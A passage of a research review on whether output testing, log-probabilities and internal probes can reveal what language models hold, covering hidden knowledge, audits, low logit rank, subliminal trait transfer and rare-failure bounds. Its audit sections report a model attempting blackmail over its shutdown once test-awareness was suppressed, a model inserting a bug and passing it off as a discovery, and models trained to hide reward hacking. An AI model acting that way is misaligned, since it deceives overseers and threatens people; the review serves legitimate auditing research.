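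The claim that the visible share shrinks doesn't fit Guda's own measurements either. The remainder has more directions in a larger model, but its effective width does not grow. Llama 70B has twice the hidden size of Llama 8B but almost the same effective width in all three groups.

Another problem with calling the remainder hard to see is that, apart from the predicted token's row, Guda sorts directions by how much they vary across prompts, not by how strongly W amplifies them. Guda reports that the predicted token's row is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, at an average angle of 84° to 87°, but two directions picked at random in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

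Guda states several limitations. The groups are a way of measuring the vectors and need not correspond to separate parts of the model. The theory of why a narrow interface would be useful does not predict its width. The main measurements use only the last token of each prompt, and the experiments do not identify which attention heads or neurons are responsible. The remainder could be interpreted in other ways. Guda also did not test whether the leading and second groups separate the tokens that compete in a given prediction, or whether starting from another token's row or a random direction would give the same results.

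Guda's experiments on the remainder are the best evidence against blindness. When Guda scrambled the remainder once, in an early layer, while preserving its length, the next-token probabilities changed by an average KL divergence of 2.8, compared with 0.05 for a random rotation of the leading group. In a related test on text generation, 6% of the answers stayed identical to the originals, and 65% differed from the first token onward. When Guda replaced the remainder at each step with the one from the previous step, every answer in all ten models changed within the first two tokens.

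These disturbances are drastic, since the remainder is so large that scrambling it affects nearly the whole vector. They show that outputs depend on the remainder, but not that a tester could work out what it contains. Most of the scrambled models still wrote sensible text, and only 2.5% of the answers broke down, so someone who saw only the new answer would usually have no reason to suspect a disturbance. This limits output testing, but the limit would exist even if W amplified every direction equally.

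Small effects can also add up over a long answer. Suppose an internal difference shifts every 50-50 choice between words, such as "cup" and "glass", to 55-45. A single choice provides almost no evidence of the difference, but over 1,000 such choices the KL divergence adds up to 5. A tester who knew both sets of probabilities could then typically tell which one was in use with odds of about 150 to 1. A tester who didn't know what difference to look for would find it much harder.

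Guda accepts part of this point. A written chain of reasoning exposes more of the computation than a single output does, because each token is another observation, though each still passes through the same output layer. When Guda rotated the second group at every step of the answer, only 28% of the changed answers differed at the first token, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of the changes. On average, the first difference came after more than five identical tokens.

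## Do models hold information that their answers do not show?

Language models hold information that a given answer does not show, but a longer or different test would often reveal it. Some of this information matters only for later tokens, and some stays in earlier layers and never reaches the final hidden state. Testers have the most difficulty with facts that a model seems to store but almost never outputs. The rank of the output layer is unlikely to cause any of these gaps.

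### Information that only later tokens need

Imagine a source that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this pattern. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the next bit is random. If they see "10" instead, either bit could be the random one. If the 0 was random, the next bit is 0, and if the 1 was random, the next bit is 1.

The next token is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both contexts, but the next two tokens have different probabilities.

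| Next two tokens | After "01" | After "10" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 50% | 0% |
| 01 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 11 | 0% | 25% |

A tester who reads only the next-token probabilities of a perfect model can't tell the contexts "01" and "10" apart. The output layer's rank isn't the cause, since one hidden coordinate is enough to produce any distribution over two tokens. But the tester can distinguish the contexts by adding a 0 to both prompts, because the next token is always 0 after "010" and always 1 after "100".

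*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this source as an example. In the paper, a "belief state" is the set of probabilities that an ideal reader assigns to the source's possible positions. After each token, the reader rules out the positions that could not have produced it and reweights the rest. A model that predicts well has to distinguish contexts with different belief states, even if their next-token probabilities are the same.

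To test whether transformers do this, they trained small ones on text from two other artificial sources, then tried to compute the belief states from the models' internal vectors by linear regression. For a source with three hidden states and three tokens, the final layer's vectors were enough, and the recovered beliefs reproduced the fractal pattern that the theory predicts.

The other source produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but worked on all the layers' vectors combined. The distances between the model's representations closely followed the distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was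 only 0.31.

This result fits the design of a transformer. Later positions draw only on the outputs of earlier layers, so the final hidden state can omit information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

The experiments were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a model has, so a real model would have to compress them. The regression shows only that the beliefs are present, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models compute them by the ideal reader's rule.

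If two belief states differ in what they predict, some continuation has a different probability under each. A long enough test can reveal the difference if it includes that continuation. In the example, one extra token is enough. If the difference appears only after an unusual question, the tester has to ask that question.

### Information that stays in earlier layers

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to read some of this information in large models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a chosen layer, they calculate how a small change in a vector there would change the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions. Averaging this over 1,000 texts gives a d-by-d matrix J. Their "Jacobian lens" then turns any vector v from that layer into a score for every token:

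softmax(W · norm(Jv))

A high score for a word means that v would, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to say that word now or later, so a word can score high even when the model is not about to say it. In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in several middle layers and the rest of "crookedly" first in the last few.

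The researchers also changed such vectors to see whether the model uses them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

At any position, only about 25 of these word directions are clearly active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's vectors. Yet this small part largely determines what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for a different item into a part made of word directions and a remainder, and swapped in one part at a time. Swapping in the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five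 most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the remainder held about 93% of the variance.

The remainder still affects the output. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

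Line lengths gave a similar result. The model broke lines at about the right column while the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. When they swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65 but the line breaks did not move.

The lens can therefore miss information that guides a model's behavior. The behavioral test did better here because the line breaks depended on the count and the model stated the count when asked directly. However, it is hard for a tester to know which question to ask.

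Written reasoning helps because it puts some of a model's intermediate steps where a tester can read them. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active word directions at each position, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed at most questions that need an unstated intermediate step. On school math problems, the suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps, probably because writing them out replaced some of the internal work.

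### Facts that a model ranks correctly but rarely states

A model could also store a fact that it doesn't state even when asked directly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has "hidden knowledge" if a scoring method that reads its internal states does better than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

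They compared three output-based scorers with one internal scorer:

- the probability that the model generates the answer;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- P(True), for which the model sees the question and a proposed answer and chooses between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect;
- a linear probe, trained to tell correct from incorrect answers using the model's internal state after it has read both the question and the answer.

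One example question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave the following scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
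| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, which Gekhman and colleagues count as perfect knowledge because their definition requires only the right order, not confidence. The probe gives even its highest-scoring answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" scores only slightly above "BMW Group".

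The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the true answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and it agreed with human judgments more than 99% of the time.

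The probe beat all three output-based scorers for every model and every type of question. On average, its score was 40% higher than the best output-based scorer's. The gap varied widely between models, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. The figure fell to 7.2% when the true answer also had to have a generation probability below 1%.

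Sampling more answers and choosing the best therefore improves accuracy only modestly. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the probe to select from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the true answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy with the probe would have been 32.0%.

### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

Because the probe is trained on labeled answers, some of the knowledge attributed to the model could come from the probe's training. The probe is unlikely to have memorized the facts, since Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, and halving the training set to 1,000 questions barely changed the results. But it could have learned general signs of a correct answer, such as what a typical author's name looks like.

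The training examples also affect what a probe learns to detect. If the wrong answers come from outside the model, the probe may learn to detect answers that the model is unlikely to give. If they come from questions the model can't answer, the probe may learn to detect hard questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and sampled at a high temperature until it also produced a wrong answer.

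If a probe on a different model predicts a model's correct answers as well as a probe on the model itself, the signal isn't specific to the model under test. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus* on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their probes used only the question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. On full test sets, a probe on another model usually did about as well as a probe on the model itself.

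But the models got the same questions right or wrong about 80% of the time on factual tests and 75% of the time in math, which could hide a difference. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, each model's own probe now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in math. This selection favors a model's own probe, because a probe that relies on signs of the other model's success will now predict wrongly. Even so, the result suggests that internal states carry some information specific to each model's factual memory.

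This does not directly replicate the hidden-knowledge study. That study's probe compared different answers to the same question, so question difficulty alone could not produce its rankings. Still, the small advantage suggests that much of what probes detect is common to many models.

Other researchers doubt that these signals reflect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that false answers based on strong associations can pass through nearly the same internal steps as correct ones. It concludes that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the recalled answer is correct. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) includes the answer "Mostly Not".

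By contrast, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that trained probes consistently chose the right option more often than the models did. This supports the idea of a gap, but the same objection about training applies. Researchers also disagree about what it means for a model to know something. *Beyond Questions* (2026), for example, measures knowledge by a model's outputs alone, which excludes any knowledge that never affects them.

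The definition of hidden knowledge also requires the internal scorer to beat every output-based scorer, but the study tested only three, none of them trained. Full log-probabilities usually determine the final hidden state, so a trained scorer that reads all of them could usually match any linear probe on that state. A hidden fact would therefore have to be readable only from earlier layers. Even then, a complicated enough scorer might reconstruct the prompt from the log-probabilities and rerun the model, so the definition needs a limit on how complicated a scorer may be. The study shows that a simple probe beats some simple uses of the output, which is a weaker but still useful result.

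### Why does the model not state what the probe finds?

Rank can't explain why the probe beats P(True), because P(True) compares only two tokens. If w_A and w_B are the output layer's rows for "A" and "B", then

log(p_A / p_B) = (w_A − w_B) · h.

If the output layer's rows for two tokens differ, moving the hidden state h along one direction can set the odds between those tokens to any positive value. In the four-token model, the log odds of A against B are x − y, so h = (2, 0) gives A 88% of the probability that A and B share. The probe's judgment is also a single number, so an output layer of rank 1 could express it. P(True) was the best output-based scorer in every comparison, but it did worse than the probe.

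Rank could matter more for generating an answer, since a name's tokens compete with the whole vocabulary. But even a limited output layer can usually get a few likely tokens right, and trained models can do this for many more. In the Volvo example, the model sometimes answered "Volvo", so its output layer did not prevent it from starting the correct name.

The difficulty of recall better explains much of the gap. Generating an answer requires finding it among many possibilities, while P(True) and the probe only require recognizing an answer that is supplied. People likewise recognize names they can't recall. P(True) did better than the generation probability throughout the study, which fits this explanation.

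*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also argues that recall is the main problem. It counts a fact as stored if a model can complete a statement of the fact when given the preceding source text. A model can pass this test and still fail to answer a differently worded question about the same fact.

If recall is the problem, letting a model reason first should help, even with simple facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that it did, and that reasoning produced correct answers that were otherwise "effectively unreachable". In the experiments, reasoning helped both because the extra tokens gave the model more computation, regardless of their content, and because the related facts it wrote down led it toward the answer. A thousand direct answers may therefore miss a fact that would appear after some reasoning, so a tester should test with and without reasoning.

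The probe and P(True) are both given the answer, so recall doesn't explain why the probe does better. One likely reason is that the probe is trained, while P(True) depends on the model's response to a single prompt that may not suit the model. Another is that the probe reads whichever layer works best, and later layers may not carry that information through to the choice between "A" and "B". The study can't separate these causes, but comparing probes on each layer with a scorer trained on full log-probabilities would help separate them.

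### Do auditors need internal access?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that models hold information that their answers do not show. It calls access "black-box" if an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, and "white-box" if the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal states, compute gradients, and retrain the model. Access to output probabilities falls in between and is a form of "grey-box" access.

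Their main argument is that nobody can try every input. A black-box test can show that a failure exists, but it can't show that there are none without further assumptions. White-box access makes the search more efficient because gradients indicate which changes to an input bring a model closer to failure. For example, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were derived from ones that researchers first developed with full access to open models.

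Retraining can also restore abilities that safety training has suppressed, sometimes with only a few harmful examples. This matters most for models whose weights are public or that customers can retrain. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, because these can help them find problems they could not detect from outputs or weights.

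Their argument from internal states is weaker. They write that if no classifier could tell from a model's internal states whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be strong evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. That is true, but an auditor will rarely find such a result, because different prompts almost always produce different internal states. The classifier would usually succeed, but as Gurnee and colleagues note, a probe can recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use.

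Google argued the opposite when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim was also about source code, and an auditor can learn much less about a language model's behavior from its source code than from its weights.

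*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box tests by pointing out that they work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and discusses when auditors need more, so it partly agrees with Casper and colleagues. But its claim that the results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice is too strong if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

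The main practical objection to internal access is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices. Financial auditors and nuclear site inspectors already work under comparable restrictions.

### What audits with internal access have found and missed

Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a test in which the model reads emails about an executive who is having an affair and plans to shut it down. As the model read, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words related to tests and fiction, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

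A tester who saw only the model's actions would have reported zero blackmail attempts. But in 71% of the original runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so anyone who read that reasoning had grounds to doubt the result. The internal experiment added evidence that recognizing the test affected the model's behavior. It did not show that blackmail would be common without that recognition, since the altered model still declined in 93% of runs.

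During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" before the text mentioned any deception. An auditor could have discovered the fabrication from the transcript alone, but the lens readings made an honest mistake a less likely explanation.

The lens also detected training that ordinary answers didn't reveal. Other researchers had trained a model to score well with the biased automated graders used in its training and to conceal this aim. On ordinary prompts, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words for this model, but listed neither for a comparison model. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew the model's aim. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice these two words among many harmless ones.

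In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared on ordinary coding requests but not on other requests. They had already appeared when the model had been trained only on documents about cheating and had not yet practiced it. The words may therefore partly reflect the content of its recent training documents rather than what it was going to do.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practiced bad behavior might bypass the word directions, as the line breaks did. The lens also represents only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its readings make no sense. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns internal states into readable text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such methods can express more complex ideas but may produce descriptions that the internal states don't support.

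Researchers usually test auditing tools on models with a known secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) recovered the word "dance" from a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The paper calls for more complex test models. A fair comparison between black-box testing and tools that read a model's internal states must also give the black-box tester good tools. *AuditBench* (2026) therefore offers its automated investigator both kinds. The black-box tools let it write the beginning of a model's answer or use a second model to generate many prompts.

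*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on such models can vary considerably with how researchers use narrow training to implant the secrets, and that nobody knows how well the tools' benefits transfer to behavior that arises naturally.

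## Can tests on some prompts reveal behavior on others?

Tests on some prompts can reveal a model's typical behavior on others, because its logits after different prompts are related. The relationship is approximate, with errors large enough to hide rare behavior. The rank of the output layer limits each prediction separately, so it doesn't imply this relationship.

### A matrix of prompts and continuations

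In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty arrange a model's logits in one very large matrix. Each row is a prompt. Each column pairs a continuation, which is text placed after the prompt, with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the prompt and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the matrix includes enough continuations, one can compute the probability of any answer to a prompt, token by token, from that prompt's row alone.

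A small example has three prompts, four continuations and two tokens, "yes" and "no". Only the difference between the two logits matters, so each continuation needs one column, which gives the log odds of "yes".

| Prompt | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Continuation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| R | 3 | 1 | not measured | not measured |

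Suppose a tester knows that this matrix has rank 2. The rows of P and Q are independent, so R's row must be a weighted sum of them. The first two columns give the weights, 1.5 for P and 0.5 for Q. The missing entries are therefore 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 and 1.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−6) = −9. The tester now knows, without running the test, that the model would output "yes" about once in 8,100 tries after R and continuation 4.

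At a fixed rank, the fraction of entries that must be measured shrinks as the matrix grows. For 10,000 prompts, 10,000 continuations and a rank of 100, about 2 million well-chosen measurements would determine all 100 million entries.

The output layer does not force the example to have rank 2. A single hidden coordinate can give "yes" and "no" any odds, so the rest of the network could fill the table with any twelve numbers. If a real model's matrix has a low rank across prompts, that must come from what the network computes before the output layer.

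### How low is the rank in real models?

Golowich, Liu and Shetty used about 10,000 fragments of Wikipedia text as prompts and about 10,000 fragments of other passages as continuations. They recorded logits for the 50 most likely next tokens after each continuation. They did this for five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two OLMo models, a Llama, a Gemma and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

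In every model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α between 0.54 and 0.57. When α is above 0.5, a fixed rank gives the same relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 0.5 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. An OLMo model with random starting weights had an α of 0.37, so the low rank comes from training, and it appeared early.

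The decline looked much the same in smaller parts of the matrix, so the researchers expect it to continue in matrices too large to compute. But they also report that α, which starts only a little above 0.5, tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, so this extrapolation is uncertain.

The term "low rank" also overstates how closely a low-rank matrix can approximate the logits. A later paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measured the average error of such approximations for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The error fell roughly as 1/r^0.1, where r is the rank of the approximation. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank.

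### Answering one prompt with the outputs of others

Even a rough approximation is enough to produce readable text. The researchers wrote a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other prompts. To continue the target without running the model on it, they ran the model on each of the other prompts, combined the logits using those weights, sampled a token, added it to every prompt and repeated.

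They tested 50 targets on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens among the other prompts, and among the continuations used to find the weights, so that both became nonsense. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's real predictions, summed over 15 tokens.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Nonsense prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of other prompts' logits | 2.85 | 4.95 |
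| Earlier checkpoint of the same model, given the target | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Weighted sum, with weights fitted only to the first next token | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| Same model, seeing only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

One target described a radio station in Oklahoma and ended with "The station is". The continuation from the ordinary prompts was "owned by KFBL Radio", and the one from the nonsense prompts was "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". The third row of the table shows why longer continuations matter. Reproducing the next token is only weak evidence that the same weights will reproduce the tokens after it.

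These results don't yet show that a tester can predict a model's answer to a prompt without submitting that prompt. To find the weights, the researchers had to run the model on the target prompt followed by thousands of continuations. They expect that a different model could supply the weights, because the relationships between prompts partly carry over between models, but they left this to future work. If it works, safety filters that screen only the submitted prompts could become easier to evade.

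### Learning a whole model from queries

If the rank is exactly d, the model is equivalent to a much simpler system that stores d numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and computes the next logits from the result. Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn a close copy of such a model if it can request the full logits after any text.

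Reading text that the model has already produced is not enough, even at rank 2. For example, a model could write random bits and then a final bit that usually shows whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd. The matrix has rank 2 because the earlier bits affect the rest only through whether that count is odd or even so far. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can find the secret positions from samples. But someone who can choose the text can find them easily by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the final prediction changes. Sampling repeatedly after each chosen text would also work here, so much of the advantage comes from choosing the prompts.

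Real models have only approximately low rank. Golowich and colleagues extended the proof to this case, but the extended proof requires the approximation error to fall much faster with rank r than the measured rate of 1/r^0.1. A simplified version of the algorithm still learned something from a tiny model trained on children's stories. The resulting copy generated text such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

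### Why rare behavior is harder to predict

Suppose the last entry in R's row is −6 instead of −9, because the matrix has only approximately rank 2. The model then outputs "yes" about once in 400 tries, 20 times as often as the tester predicted. Yet the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions is about 0.005. The weighted sums of ordinary prompts had an average divergence of 0.19 per token, nearly 40 times as large. A method with errors that large can produce a plausible sentence about a radio station and still badly misestimate the probability of a rare answer.

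A prompt can also match the others on every continuation tested and differ on one that nobody tried. A trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave may affect only one row in 10,000, which barely changes the average error. For models of exactly low rank, the learning theorems guarantee only that the copy's distribution over texts is close to the original's on average. A copy that is allowed to differ by 1% could therefore omit a behavior that occurs in 0.5% of texts.

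### Do tokens that share a direction carry hidden traits?

A model's outputs on unrelated prompts can contain traces of a trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning* by training a "student" model on text from a "teacher" model. In the best-known case, they told the teacher to love owls but had it write only lists of numbers. After training on those lists, the student also preferred owls. This works mainly when both start from the same model.

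*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) proposes an explanation based on the softmax bottleneck. Tokens with similar rows in W, called "entangled" tokens, rise together when h moves. In this account, a teacher that favors "owl" also becomes slightly more likely to write "087" in its lists. Training the student to write "087" then makes "owl" more likely too.

Their evidence comes mostly from prompting. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's training lists than in the others. In a test on GPT-4.1 nano, removing tokens with a probability below 5% from the teacher's output lowered the success rate of owl transfer from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to explain only part of the effect.

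A low rank doesn't force the logits of any particular animal and number to rise together. Unless one token's row is a multiple of the other's, some change in h raises one logit and leaves the other unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,110 number tokens and 4,096 hidden coordinates, which is generally enough to set all those logits and an animal's independently. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so "087" doesn't have its own row in W. The prompting results could instead come from associations in earlier layers.

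Later measurements also weaken the explanation. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared how similar each number's row is to each animal's row with how strongly that number promoted that animal when it appeared in a prompt. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Two small Qwen models showed no positive correlation once Velmurugan scored all the digits of each number. These tests covered only prompting, so they don't settle what happens in training.

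For training, the strongest objection is an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student still acquired the trait when the training used only tokens that were not entangled. The signal came from a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers.

Blank and colleagues offer another mechanism. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal states, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student picked up almost none of the trait. This would also explain why transfer usually fails between different models, since they represent the same trait with different vectors.

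Shared output directions matter in some settings. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students to imitate a teacher that favored a certain name, but excluded the name's token from the training objective. The students' average probability for the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to 40%. Making the name's row in the output layer perpendicular to the rows of its entangled neighbors removed the effect, while random edits of the same size did not. Yet the effect grew with model size in the Pythia family, which is hard to explain if it depends on how many tokens share each hidden coordinate. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, passed mainly through earlier layers, and four kinds of audit missed it.

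### Can a tester find such a trait?

A trait acquired this way may appear only under certain prompts. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals with that prompt and 13% without it, which is close to the 9% for an untrained student.

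They also found that transfer disappeared at high LoRA ranks and when they retrained all the weights. LoRA rank describes the size of the weight update and is unrelated to the rank of W. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) reports that transfer returned with better learning rates and more data, up to a million examples. In one run, the probability of "cat" rose from the start, but for a thousand training steps almost none of the sampled answers mentioned cats, because the decoder was discarding unlikely tokens. Log-probabilities therefore revealed the trait much earlier than samples did.

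Low rank across prompts may explain why unrelated text carries such traits. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) scores each training example by how much an instruction, such as "You really love owls", raises the log-probability of its answer. For lists written by the teacher given this instruction, the average score equals the KL divergence between its lists with and without the instruction, so it is positive whenever the instruction affects the lists at all. An average of 0.01 would be too small to notice in one list but would add up to 100 over 10,000 lists. If the matrix has low rank, training on examples with positive scores pushes the student in a shared direction that also affects its answers about animals.

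To test a new prediction of this account, the researchers took ordinary preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. They kept the pairs where a chosen instruction most strengthened a model's preference for the better answer. Student models trained on these pairs followed the instruction without seeing it. In one case they answered in Spanish, although the selected data contained no Spanish. The effect also carried over to other model families.

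The explanation is still incomplete. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, state its assumptions, including that examples push different models in roughly the same direction. This assumption fits the preference data but not the number lists, which rarely transfer a trait between different models.

A tester could use the same arithmetic. By comparing a model's log-probabilities on number lists before and after training, they could detect a change even if no list mentions an animal. To identify the trait, they could check which candidate instruction shifts the original model's log-probabilities in the same way, but the right instruction would have to be among the candidates. Low rank can help a tester choose informative prompts and combine weak evidence from many of them. The tester still can't use it to rule out a rare behavior on an untested prompt,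 because the known bounds limit only the average error, and the error on a single prompt can be arbitrarily large.

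## Can sampled answers and log-probabilities show that a harmful output is rare?

Sampled answers can show that a harmful output is rare on the kinds of prompts a tester used, and log-probabilities can extend this to outputs too rare to sample. Neither can show that the output is rare on other kinds of prompts. The rank of the output layer has little to do with these limits, although it may be one reason models give small probabilities to tokens that make no sense.

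### How much do clean samples prove?

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A tester who sees no harmful answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. After 10,000 harmless answers the bound is 0.03%, which still allows about 300,000 harmful answers in a billion uses.

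The calculation uses only the number of answers, not the hidden state h or the output matrix W, so the bound is the same for a model of rank 2 and a model with no rank limit.

Public test sets are much smaller than 10,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero failures on 520 prompts puts an upper bound of one in 174 (0.57%) on the failure rate. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to one in 701. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

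The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. Medical researchers use the same 3/n rule for side effects in drug trials, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If an automated grader misses half of a model's harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Asking the same prompts repeatedly does not give independent samples of what users will experience. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces a harmful answer. A tester who picks 100 prompts at random and samples each 100 times has a 37% chance of picking none of the bad ones. In that case, all 10,000 answers would be clean, even though the model harms 1% of its users. The upper bound on the share of bad prompts would be 3%, because the tester drew only 100 prompts.

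Repeated sampling reveals failures that a single answer misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the StrongREJECT requests, which they were trained to refuse. It compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
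|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests at least once. The figures in the last column may therefore be too high, though the judge's errors alone could not easily explain such large differences between the models.

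All these bounds concern a failure the tester defined in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the total probability of failure types not yet seen in testing. A standard estimate of this probability divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of test sessions. If 30 types have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 30 in 3,000, or 1%.

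### What do log-probabilities add?

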